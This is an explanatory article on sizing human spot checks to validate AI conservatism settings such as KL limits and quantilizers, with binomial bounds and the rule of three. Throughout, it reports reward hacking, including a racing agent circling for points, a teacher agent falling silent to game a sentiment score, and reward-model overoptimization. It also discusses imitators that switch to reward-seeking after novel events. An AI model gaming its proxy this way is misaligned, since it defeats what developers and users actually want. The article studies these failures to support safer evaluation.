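# How many human judgments it takes to validate an AI system's conservatism setting

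## Conservatism settings and human spot checks

A conservatism setting is a number that sets how far an AI system may depart from behavior its developers already trust. Developers usually express it as a limit on KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far two probability distributions differ, or as a quantile. A looser setting lets the system pursue its objective harder but leaves more room for harmful outputs, so someone ought to check the chosen number. One way is a spot check, in which people read a random sample of the system's outputs and mark each one harmful or harmless. How many outputs they must read depends mostly on how rare the harm is and what the developer wants to conclude from the count.

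### Proxy scores and base policies

Developers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they optimize a proxy score, a measurable objective that may differ from what people want. In a game, the proxy may be points. For a language model, it is commonly the output of a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can fit the preference data well and still mislead once it becomes the target, because training then favors responses with high predicted reward, whose true value is unknown. Typical results are repetitive or very wordy responses that score well but people dislike.

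Simulations have produced starker cases. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent in the racing game Coastrunners that drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

Nobody demonstrating the task would have behaved like this, which suggests requiring the system to stay near a trusted or familiar policy, called the base policy. A policy is the rule a system uses to respond to its inputs, generally a probability distribution over outputs. In Carey's work, the base policy is a record of human demonstrations. For language models, it is often the model before reinforcement learning. If the system has to stay near the base policy, behavior that is very unlikely under that policy should remain unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and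 colleagues (2024) took the title of their paper, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, from this principle.

A KL restriction gives only partial protection. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy. Cohen and colleagues worry instead about the base policy, which often only imitates the people the developers trust. A careful imitator gives some probability to actions those people would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out, and optimization can then amplify those actions.

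### KL limits and penalty weights

For a policy π and a base policy π₀, the KL divergence on a given prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum runs over possible outputs y and the natural logarithm gives the answer in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree. Cohen and colleagues offer a useful reading of it: suppose an observer wonders which of the two policies is producing the outputs, and it is in fact π; the divergence is the evidence for π that the observer can expect to gather. If π gives any probability to an output that the base policy could never produce, the divergence is infinite, so every finite limit forbids such outputs. Outputs that are merely improbable under the base policy may become more common, at a price in nats.

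A developer can impose a hard limit on the divergence or charge for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the charge. Training maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r is the learned reward for response y to prompt x and β is the penalty weight. A larger β means more conservatism. The developer picks β, though, and the number of nats only emerges from training, since it depends on how much reward there is to gain by moving away.

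Cohen and colleagues found that a KL penalty became negligible once their agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, and that a penalty heavy enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They instead trained the agent with a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. The agent played a teacher, and its proxy score was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies, as rated by a small classifier. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because mutual silence earned a safe, neutral score. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82.3% of paired transcripts, and the base model better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. Detecting a gap that wide takes few comparisons, but detecting harms that occur once in thousands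 of outputs takes many more.

Tightening the constraint can also hurt performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a low penalty weight lets the policy exploit errors in the reward, while a tight constraint around a mediocre base policy keeps the system mediocre. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. Some recent developers leave the penalty out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples, whereas in 2024 Cohen and colleagues could still write that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized.

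### Quantiles

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another kind of setting, the fraction q in a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, a simple version would draw many outputs from the base policy, keep the best-scoring tenth and choose one of those at random. A smaller q means less conservatism, because the system imitates the base policy at q = 1 and approaches full optimization as q approaches 0.

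Quantilization is appealing because its guarantee doesn't require knowing which outputs are bad. Carey shows that no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. The expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore "no more than 10 times" that of relying on the base distribution, according to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work.

The guarantee does not determine which q to use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the setting as a knob that will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure", and asks how to select the acceptable level of risk. Carey's experiments give no general answer either. The quantilizers beat full optimization on the true objective in three simulated tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one of them, a hopping robot with q = 0.01. In the other two,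 the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Someone who wants to know what a given q does in a given system has to test it.

### The running example

Suppose the base policy does harm in 1 output in 10,000, and a developer is choosing between quantile 0.2 and quantile 0.1. The 1/q guarantee caps the harm rate at 5 in 10,000 for quantile 0.2 and 10 in 10,000 for quantile 0.1. The system reaches these worst cases only if every harmful output ranks in the top tenth by proxy score, but this example treats them as the true rates.

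All these rates are assumed for illustration, but they are not far-fetched. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries that produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. That finding concerns single queries and relies on an automated judge, so it is weak evidence about the average rate across everything users ask.

### A spot check from start to finish

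The developer first writes down what counts as harmful, how many outputs reviewers will read and which result will lead to which decision. Someone then draws prompts at random from the traffic the system will face, or from the closest available record of it, and generates one output per prompt at the setting under test. If the check compares two settings, each gets its own outputs, and everything else about the system stays the same.

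Before reviewers see the outputs, someone shuffles them and removes every sign of which setting produced them. A reviewer who knows that an answer came from the looser setting may look harder for problems and mark a borderline answer as harmful because of its source. Reviewers judge each output against the written definition and record 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Nobody matches outputs to settings or adds up the 1s until every verdict is recorded.

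Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studies a procedure similar to a spot check for harm. Models respond to prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, and each human judgment is recorded as 0 or 1. Lee's evaluators choose which of two models' responses they prefer, whereas evaluators in a spot check for harm judge each output on its own.

Human spot checks estimate the harm rate, which is the probability that an output, sampled as in actual use, is harmful under the stated definition. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing the scoring rule or the way prompts are chosen changes the harm rate, even if the model stays the same.

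### From a count to a conclusion

If each of n outputs has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, and reviewers make no mistakes (real ones do), the number of harms X follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The expected number of harms in n outputs is np, where p is the probability that an output is harmful. At quantile 0.1, p is 10 in 10,000, so reviewers who check 1,000 outputs will find one harm on average, but about 37% of the time they will find none. At quantile 0.2, the expected count is one half, and they will find none about 61% of the time.

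A check also needs a decision rule. Suppose the developer sets the limit at 5 harms per 10,000 outputs and rejects a setting if reviewers find three or more harms in 1,000 outputs. A setting exactly at the limit will still fail by chance about 1.4% of the time. This is the false-positive rate, and statisticians commonly accept up to 5%. Rejecting at two or more harms would raise the rate to 9%, and there is no rule in between because harms come in whole numbers.

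Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If the setting under test is quantile 0.1, which causes harm at twice the limit, three or more harms appear in 1,000 outputs only about 8% of the time. The check therefore misses a doubling of the harm rate about 92% of the time. The usual target for power is 80%. Comparisons in the running example use that target with a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for more harm at the looser setting.

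A confidence bound uses the count to give a range for p. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which reviewers would see a count this low or lower only 5% of the time. Over many checks, such bounds lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. One harm in 1,000 outputs gives an estimated rate of 10 in 10,000, but the upper bound is about 47 in 10,000. When reviewers find no harm in n outputs, the bound is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

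### Bounding one setting and comparing two

A developer can use a spot check to test whether one setting's harm rate is below a limit, or whether one setting does more harm than another. These tests are easy to confuse because both involve the same reading and counting, but they support different decisions. Showing that the harm rate at quantile 0.1 is below the limit can justify deploying that setting. To justify giving up performance for the tighter setting, quantile 0.2, the developer needs some evidence that it does less harm.

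Comparing two models' harm rates usually takes far more judgments than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur calculates how many prompts each task needs at a harm rate of 1%. With 299 prompts, a model at that rate has less than a 5% chance of showing no harm, so a clean result is decent evidence that the true rate is lower. Detecting that a second model has half that rate, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 7,358 in total. AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough for the bound but has only 22.6% power for the comparison.

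The contrast slightly overstates how many more prompts a comparison needs, because good models often fail the 299-prompt test. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would show at least one harm in 299 prompts about 78% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 2,000 prompts and a rule that allows a few harms. A comparison still needs far more, at 7,358, because it involves two noisy counts instead of one count and a fixed limit.

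The running example has the same twofold difference in harm rates as Kaur's, but its rates are ten times lower, and the number of outputs needed to detect the difference rises roughly in proportion to the rarity of the harm. With 1,000 outputs at each setting, quantile 0.1 would show more harms than quantile 0.2 only about 47% of the time. Otherwise, the counts would tie or quantile 0.2 would show more.

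Lee finds that inconclusive human evaluations of preferences often reflect too few judgments, and warns against reading them as evidence that two models are equal. By Lee's formula, detecting a preference for a model that wins 56% of its comparisons takes about 731 judgments for 90% power, even though each judgment is a vote for one model or the other. Spot checks for rare harms are a harder case because nearly every judgment finds no harm at either setting.

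## How a KL or quantile setting changes the harm rate

The number of judgments a comparison needs depends on how far apart the two harm rates are, which nobody knows before the check. Each setting does put a ceiling on the harm rate that is known in advance. A quantile's ceiling is low enough to use for planning, but a KL limit's is usually too high to help. The true rate can lie anywhere below the ceiling, and a looser setting sometimes does less harm than a tighter one.

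### Ceilings from quantiles and best-of-n sampling

Let h be the base policy's harm rate, which is 1 in 10,000 in the running example. Carey proves the 1/q guarantee, that the quantilizer's harm rate is at most h/q. The quantilizer produces only outputs in the top fraction q, which have a total probability of q under the base policy, so it multiplies their probabilities by 1/q to make them sum to 1. An output that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most 1/q times what it had. Summing over the harmful outputs gives the bound.

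Best-of-n sampling has a similar ceiling. The system draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It can return a harmful output only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, which has probability 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ and is never more than n·h. Best of 10 therefore has the same ceiling as quantile 0.1, and best of 5 the same as quantile 0.2. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n multiplies the probability of each output by n·Qⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher. Since Q is at most 1, no output becomes more than n times as likely, which gives the same ceiling.

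Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers had long reported this formula as exact. The paper's counterexample is a base policy with two equally likely outputs. As n grows, best-of-n almost always picks the better output, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every response is very improbable, as is typical of long text. It gives 0.81 nats for best of 5 and 1.40 nats for best of 10.

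### The ceiling from a KL limit

Suppose the developer allows a divergence of at most K nats per response. To find the highest possible harm rate, imagine an observer who learns only whether each output was harmful. This observer has less evidence about which policy is at work than someone who reads the whole output, so the divergence between the two-outcome distributions cannot exceed the full divergence. If p is the harm rate under the new policy, then

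$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{h} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-h} \;\le\; K$$

The ceiling is the largest p that satisfies this inequality. A policy reaches it by multiplying the probability of every harmful output by p/h and the probability of every harmless output by (1 − p)/(1 − h), so no tighter bound is possible without further facts about the system. The inequality also holds when p, h and K are averaged over the same prompts.

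With a base harm rate h of 1 in 10,000, a KL limit of 1 nat allows a harm rate of about 16%. Even a limit of 0.1 nat allows about 2.3%, more than 200 times the base rate. A developer relying on KL alone would need a limit of about 0.0014 nats to guarantee the same ceiling as quantile 0.1. Once the limit reaches ln(1/h), here 9.21 nats, it allows every output to be harmful.

| Setting | Largest KL from the base policy (nats) | Ceiling on harms per 10,000 outputs |
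|---|---|---|
| Quantile 0.2 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Quantile 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Best of 5 | 0.81 | 5 |
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 10 |
| KL limit of 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 10 |
| KL limit of 0.1 | 0.1 | about 230 |
| KL limit of 1 | 1 | about 1,600 |
| KL limit of 2.30 | 2.30 | about 3,200 |
| KL limit of 9.21 or more | 9.21 or more | 10,000 |

Making the harm rarer in the base policy barely lowers the harm rate that a KL limit allows. For small p the inequality is roughly p·(ln(p/h) − 1) ≤ K, so the base rate h enters only through a logarithm. If one in a million of the base policy's outputs were harmful, a limit of 1 nat would still allow a harm rate of about 9.5%.

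### Why a quantile caps harm better than a KL limit

If the base policy's harm rate is 1 in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer's harm rate cannot exceed 10 in 10,000. The quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the base policy, but a KL limit of 2.30 nats alone allows harm in about 32% of outputs. The two harm rates differ because KL only averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the new policy's outputs. Every output of the 0.1-quantilizer is ten times as likely as before, so each contributes ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Under a KL limit alone, the ratios can vary, so a policy can reach the same average by making harmful outputs about 3,200 times as likely and leaving the proportions among the harmless ones unchanged.

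*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which make the relationship precise. Each divergence has an order, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. KL is the limit at order 1. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. A quantile setting caps that ratio, so it also limits the infinite-order divergence.

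The chi-squared divergence, which corresponds to order 2, falls in between. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, derive a bound for systems that filter outputs for safety before ranking them, and the same algebra works without a filter. If the chi-squared divergence is at most c, the harm rate is at most

$$h + \sqrt{c\,h\,(1-h)}$$

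A 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9. Capping chi-squared divergence at 9 allows a harm rate of about 3%, which is a tenth of what the matching KL limit allows but 30 times the maximum under the 0.1-quantilizer.

Cohen and colleagues write in their introduction that when very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, a KL constraint "ensures they remain very unlikely". These figures show that this is false at ordinary KL limits for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. Even the tighter of their two limits, 10 nats for a conversation, would permit an outcome with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 to occur in every conversation.

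The claim does hold for astronomically rare outcomes. For a limit of 1 nat to keep a harm below 1 in 1,000, the base rate would have to be below about 1 in 10⁴³⁷. Individual strings of text do have probabilities that small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama 2-chat that using it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But a dangerous answer can take countless wordings, which together are far more probable than any one of them. A KL limit therefore protects well against particular strings of gibberish but only weakly against kinds of bad answer that the base policy already gives now and then.

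Cohen and colleagues make a stronger argument when they compare KL with total variation distance, which measures how much probability a policy has moved, regardless of which outputs gained it. A total variation limit of 0.1 would allow harm in 10% of outputs even if the base policy never did harm. Any finite KL limit would keep the harm rate at zero in that case.

### Per-response and whole-conversation limits

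A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing what unit of text it covers. A hundred-token response at 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 1 nat, which puts the ceiling on the harm rate at 16%. For a conversation, the total is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, and this total limits the harm rate for the conversation as a whole.

Dividing the total divergence by the number of responses can be badly misleading. Suppose the base policy falls into a harmful pattern at the start of 1 conversation in 10,000 and then stays in it. Its harm rate per response is also 1 in 10,000. A system allowed 2 nats of divergence over a conversation of 20 responses could enter the pattern in about 28% of conversations. It can then follow the base policy, which continues the pattern, so the later responses add no divergence. The average divergence is only 0.1 nats per response, but 28%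 of responses are harmful. Putting 0.1 nats and the average base rate into the formula would give 2.3%.

The teacher agent that Cohen and colleagues trained behaved similarly. It used a large part of its KL budget early in the conversation to switch to silence, and staying silent then added very little divergence. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token had fallen. They advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

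A developer can still use a per-response limit to plan a spot check of single responses, as long as the base rate was measured in the same kind of context. A base rate measured on opening messages does not measure what the base policy does twenty turns into a conversation that has already gone wrong.

### Why actual harm rates fall below the ceilings

The ceilings assume that the proxy score favors harmful outputs as strongly as possible, which is usually unlikely. For a quantilizer, the exact harm rate is s·h/q, where s is the share of the base policy's harmful outputs that rank in the top fraction q. If the proxy score is unrelated to harm, s equals q and the harm rate stays at the base rate h for every quantile, so there is no true difference for a spot check to detect between quantiles 0.2 and 0.1.

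The same formula limits how much worse the looser setting can be. Any harmful output in the top tenth is also in the top fifth, so s cannot be larger at quantile 0.1 than at quantile 0.2. The harm rate at 0.1 is therefore at most twice the rate at 0.2, and when h is 1 in 10,000, it is at most 5 in 10,000 higher. The running example assumes this maximum gap, which makes it the easiest case for reviewers. If most of the harmful outputs in the top fifth rank below the top tenth, the harm rate is lower at quantile 0.1 than at 0.2.

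For a system trained with a KL penalty, the result depends on how the penalty weight β interacts with the reward. Beirami and colleagues and Gui and colleagues both give the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Its harm rate is h times the average of e^(r/β) over the base policy's harmful outputs, divided by the average over all the base policy's outputs. Suppose the scores of harmful outputs have the same distribution as those of harmless ones, but shifted up by 0.1. The odds of harm are then multiplied by e^(0.1/β). With β = 0.1 the harm rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 2.7 in 10,000, and with β = 0.05 it rises to about 7.4 in 10,000. If the scores of harmful outputs were 0.1 lower instead, loosening the penalty would reduce harm. With no difference in scores, both values of β would give the same harm rate, however many nats separated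 the two policies.

In one experiment, Wachi and colleagues found that choosing from more candidate responses could raise or lower the harm rate, depending on the reward model. They sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 adversarial prompts, removed those that the safety filter Llama Guard rejected, and used a reward model to choose the best of the rest. An automated classifier then judged whether the chosen response was unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model and the same candidates, filter and safety labels, the share instead fell to 6.8%.

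Wachi and colleagues also tested a more conservative sampler, which limits chi-squared divergence. With Skywork and 256 candidates, 8.7% of its responses were unsafe, against 6.8% for plain best-of-n. A more conservative setting can therefore raise the harm rate. These results don't show how often that happens for harms of 1 in 10,000, because they come from adversarial prompts, where about one response in eleven was already unsafe.

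Other recent work also measures harm separately from the usual training figures. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) introduces a training method called RePULSe, which gave lower probabilities of bad outputs than a standard method with a modified reward, at similar average reward with the KL penalty included. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade the harmlessness of responses. The prompt defines grades of 0, 1 and 2 but then requires a grade of 1, 2 or 3, so it is hard to know what the grades mean.

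Gui and colleagues point out that policies at the same KL level can behave very differently. In their experiments, response length varied widely, but the estimated KL did not reflect this. They add that the estimate is unreliable because developers must compute it from a limited sample of very long outputs.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty makes optimization safe when the proxy score contains errors. Their answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. They prove that when the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

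By the two-outcome formula, moving a small probability α onto outputs with a much smaller base probability b adds roughly α·ln(α/b) nats of KL divergence. Suppose scores above t occur with probability 1/t², so that scores above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs raises its average score by about 10 and adds less than 0.0002 nats. With an exponential tail, the extreme outputs would be so improbable that the KL divergence needed for the same gain could not shrink toward zero.

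In the worst case, such a policy has a huge proxy score and is no more useful than the base policy. The extreme outputs may also be so rare that a spot check of a few thousand would probably contain none. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality.

It is unclear whether real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, although the results for one were ambiguous on random text. They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so their reassuring result may not apply either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar difference in a simple model where the proxy equals the true goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors do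 little damage, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

Zhang and colleagues have since proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite in cases where a KL limit does not. In their experiments, higher-order penalties also kept the proxy reward closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did. However, the researchers deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens, so the experiments support higher-order penalties but don't show that deployed systems need them.

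### Base policies that imitate people

Every ceiling so far starts from the base policy's harm rate, and an imitator's harm rate may be higher than that of the people it copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that keeping a system close to an imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to those people. Suppose the people never take some harmful action, the imitator takes it once in 10,000 outputs, and the optimized system takes it 10 times in 10,000. The system's divergence from the imitator can be tiny even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

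They also prove a stronger result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weights many candidate explanations of the people's behavior by their simplicity and their fit to the record. Every candidate has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward. Both fit the record equally well, so the variant gets less weight only because its description is longer. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives such variants about a millionth of its total weight. A system could then adopt the reward-seeking behavior with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats over its whole lifetime.

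More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues show that the safe KL limit can increase only extremely slowly as the training data grows. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, but the silent teacher experiment gave some support to the argument. A KL limit of 10 nats lets a system always do something that the base policy does in about 1 in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that a teacher repeatedly ignored a student in even 1 in 22,000 training conversations, so the imitator had probably overestimated how often people do this.

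Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible candidate model gives it, and the probability left over is the chance that it asks a person for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute the imitator, but suggested that an ensemble of models might be a first step. Until something like it exists, a developer should measure h by sampling the base policy, rather than assume that the policy behaves as well as the demonstrators did.

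### Early human ratings at several KL levels

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used different KL penalties to train models that summarize Reddit posts, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported a similar pattern, with human ratings best at KL penalty weights of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

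These experiments measured the overall quality of the outputs. A harm that occurs in 10 of 10,000 outputs would barely change the average rating. The penalty weight with the best ratings could therefore have a higher rate of rare harm than nearby weights, and the ratings curve would not show it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model, which made it easy to measure many KL levels. At a given KL divergence, training with a KL penalty raised the proxy score but produced no measurable gain in the gold score. This is further evidence against inferring safety from KL divergence, although the gold score also measured general quality.

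### Choosing the smallest difference worth detecting

Before sampling, the developer has to decide how small a difference in harm rates the check should be able to detect, based on the decision at stake. Suppose answers at quantile 0.1 are worth $0.001 more per output than answers at quantile 0.2, and each harm costs $5. Quantile 0.1, the looser setting, then breaks even if it causes 2 more harms per 10,000 outputs. If the difference is smaller, the developer should prefer quantile 0.1 even though it causes more harm.

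The check should be designed to detect the smallest difference in harm rate at which a wrong choice matters. Designing it around 2 in 10,000 would be wasteful, because at exactly that difference a wrong choice costs nothing. For a system that produces a million outputs a day, a true difference of 4 in 10,000 would make the looser setting a net loss of $1,000 a day. If that is the smallest loss the developer cares about, the check should be able to detect a difference of 4 in 10,000. If the developer doesn't want to put a price on a harm, it can ask how many extra cases a day would change its decision. At the same volume, 100 extra cases a day is a difference of 1 in 10,000.

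The ceiling is sometimes enough to choose between settings without any review. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, quantile 0.1 can cause at most 5 more harms per 10,000 outputs than quantile 0.2. If each harm cost less than $2, quantile 0.1, the looser setting, would be worth choosing whatever the reviewers found.

KL limits offer no such shortcut. A developer who planned around the ceilings for 0.1 nats and 1 nat would expect harm rates of 2.3% and 16%, and would conclude that fewer than a hundred outputs per setting were enough. If the true rates were 5 and 10 in 10,000, a sample that small would most likely contain no harmful outputs. It is also a mistake to define the smallest difference that matters as whatever the budgeted number of judgments can detect. The required sample grows steeply as the difference shrinks, so a check sized to the budget may detect only differences too large to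 be plausible.

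## What zero observed harms proves

A spot check for a rare harm often finds none. If a setting does harm in 5 of every 10,000 outputs, most samples of 1,000 will contain no harmful ones. When the observed rate is zero, the developer still needs to know how high the true rate could be. The textbook formula for a confidence interval fails here because its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the sample size, is zero whenever p̂ is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns medical researchers that such approximate methods do not apply when a study finds no adverse events. The binomial distribution gives a valid upper bound on the true rate.

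### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check n outputs and find no harm. If the true harm rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance shrinks as p grows, so a high rate is hard to square with a clean sheet. To find the 95% upper bound, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

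James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None reported a patient losing a limb or dying because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, so the smallest series had shown almost nothing about safety.

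Solving the exact equation for n gives the number of clean outputs needed to put the harm rate below a chosen limit. That number is 299 for a limit of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The rule of three gives 300, 3,000 and 30,000. The rule is less accurate in small samples. After 10 clean outputs it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. After 20 the figures are 15% and 13.9%, and after 100 they are 3% and 2.95%. The rule's bound is always higher than the exact one, so it never makes a system look safer than the exact calculation does.

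A developer using a quantilizer could also try to bound its harm rate by testing the base policy. If the base policy's harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the 1/q guarantee caps the rate at quantile 0.1 at 1 in 1,000, without any review of the quantilizer's own outputs. But showing this requires 29,956 base-policy outputs with no harm among them, whereas checking quantile 0.1 directly requires 2,995. The larger sample covers every quantile at once. In the running example, though, it would almost certainly include a harmful output, because a base policy that does harm in exactly 1 of 10,000 outputs has only a 5% chance of producing 29,956 harmless ones.

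All these figures assume that reviewers catch every harm and that the outputs are independent. If either assumption is wrong, observing zero harms usually proves less.

### What the 95% means

The 95% describes how often such bounds hold over many checks, not the probability that the harm rate is below the bound after one check finds no harms. That probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand. If a setting was almost certainly dangerous before the check, it is probably still dangerous after the check finds no harms.

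The 3 in the bound limits the expected number of harms, and the actual number varies around it. Finding no harms in 3,000 outputs therefore doesn't show that the next 3,000 will contain at most three, as Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. If the true rate were 3/n, the next n outputs would contain more than three harms about 35% of the time. After n clean outputs, Tuyl and colleagues put the confidence that the next n will contain at most three harms at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and they suggest a "Rule of Four" for forecasts.

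Some sources give a larger numerator than 3 because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.025 gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n. Bland's *Detecting a single event* tabulates these limits. For 1,000 harm-free observations, the limit is 0.37%, compared with 0.30% under the one-sided rule. Bland's advice that 350 harm-free cases are enough to be fairly sure of a rate below 1% comes from a rounded table entry, and the exact two-sided requirement is 368. A developer who only wants to know whether the rate is below a threshold can use the one-sided bound, because the lower limit is zero anyway when no harms are observed.

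### How a Bayesian reading depends on the prior

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that the harm rate is below some value, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes what the developer believed about the rate before the check. A common choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a harms in a + b outputs. After n clean outputs, a stays the same and b grows by n.

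Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a = b = 1 and gives a 95% bound of about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 0.5 and gives about 1.9/n. As a and b approach zero, so does the bound. Statisticians call all these priors noninformative, yet they give different bounds when no harms are observed. They are also unrealistic for rare harms, since each assigns a 50% chance that more than half of all outputs are harmful.

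Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge, and illustrate it with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old X-ray contrast agent caused serious reactions in 15 of 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with the old agent's risk as its mean and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. This lowered the bound to 0.11%.

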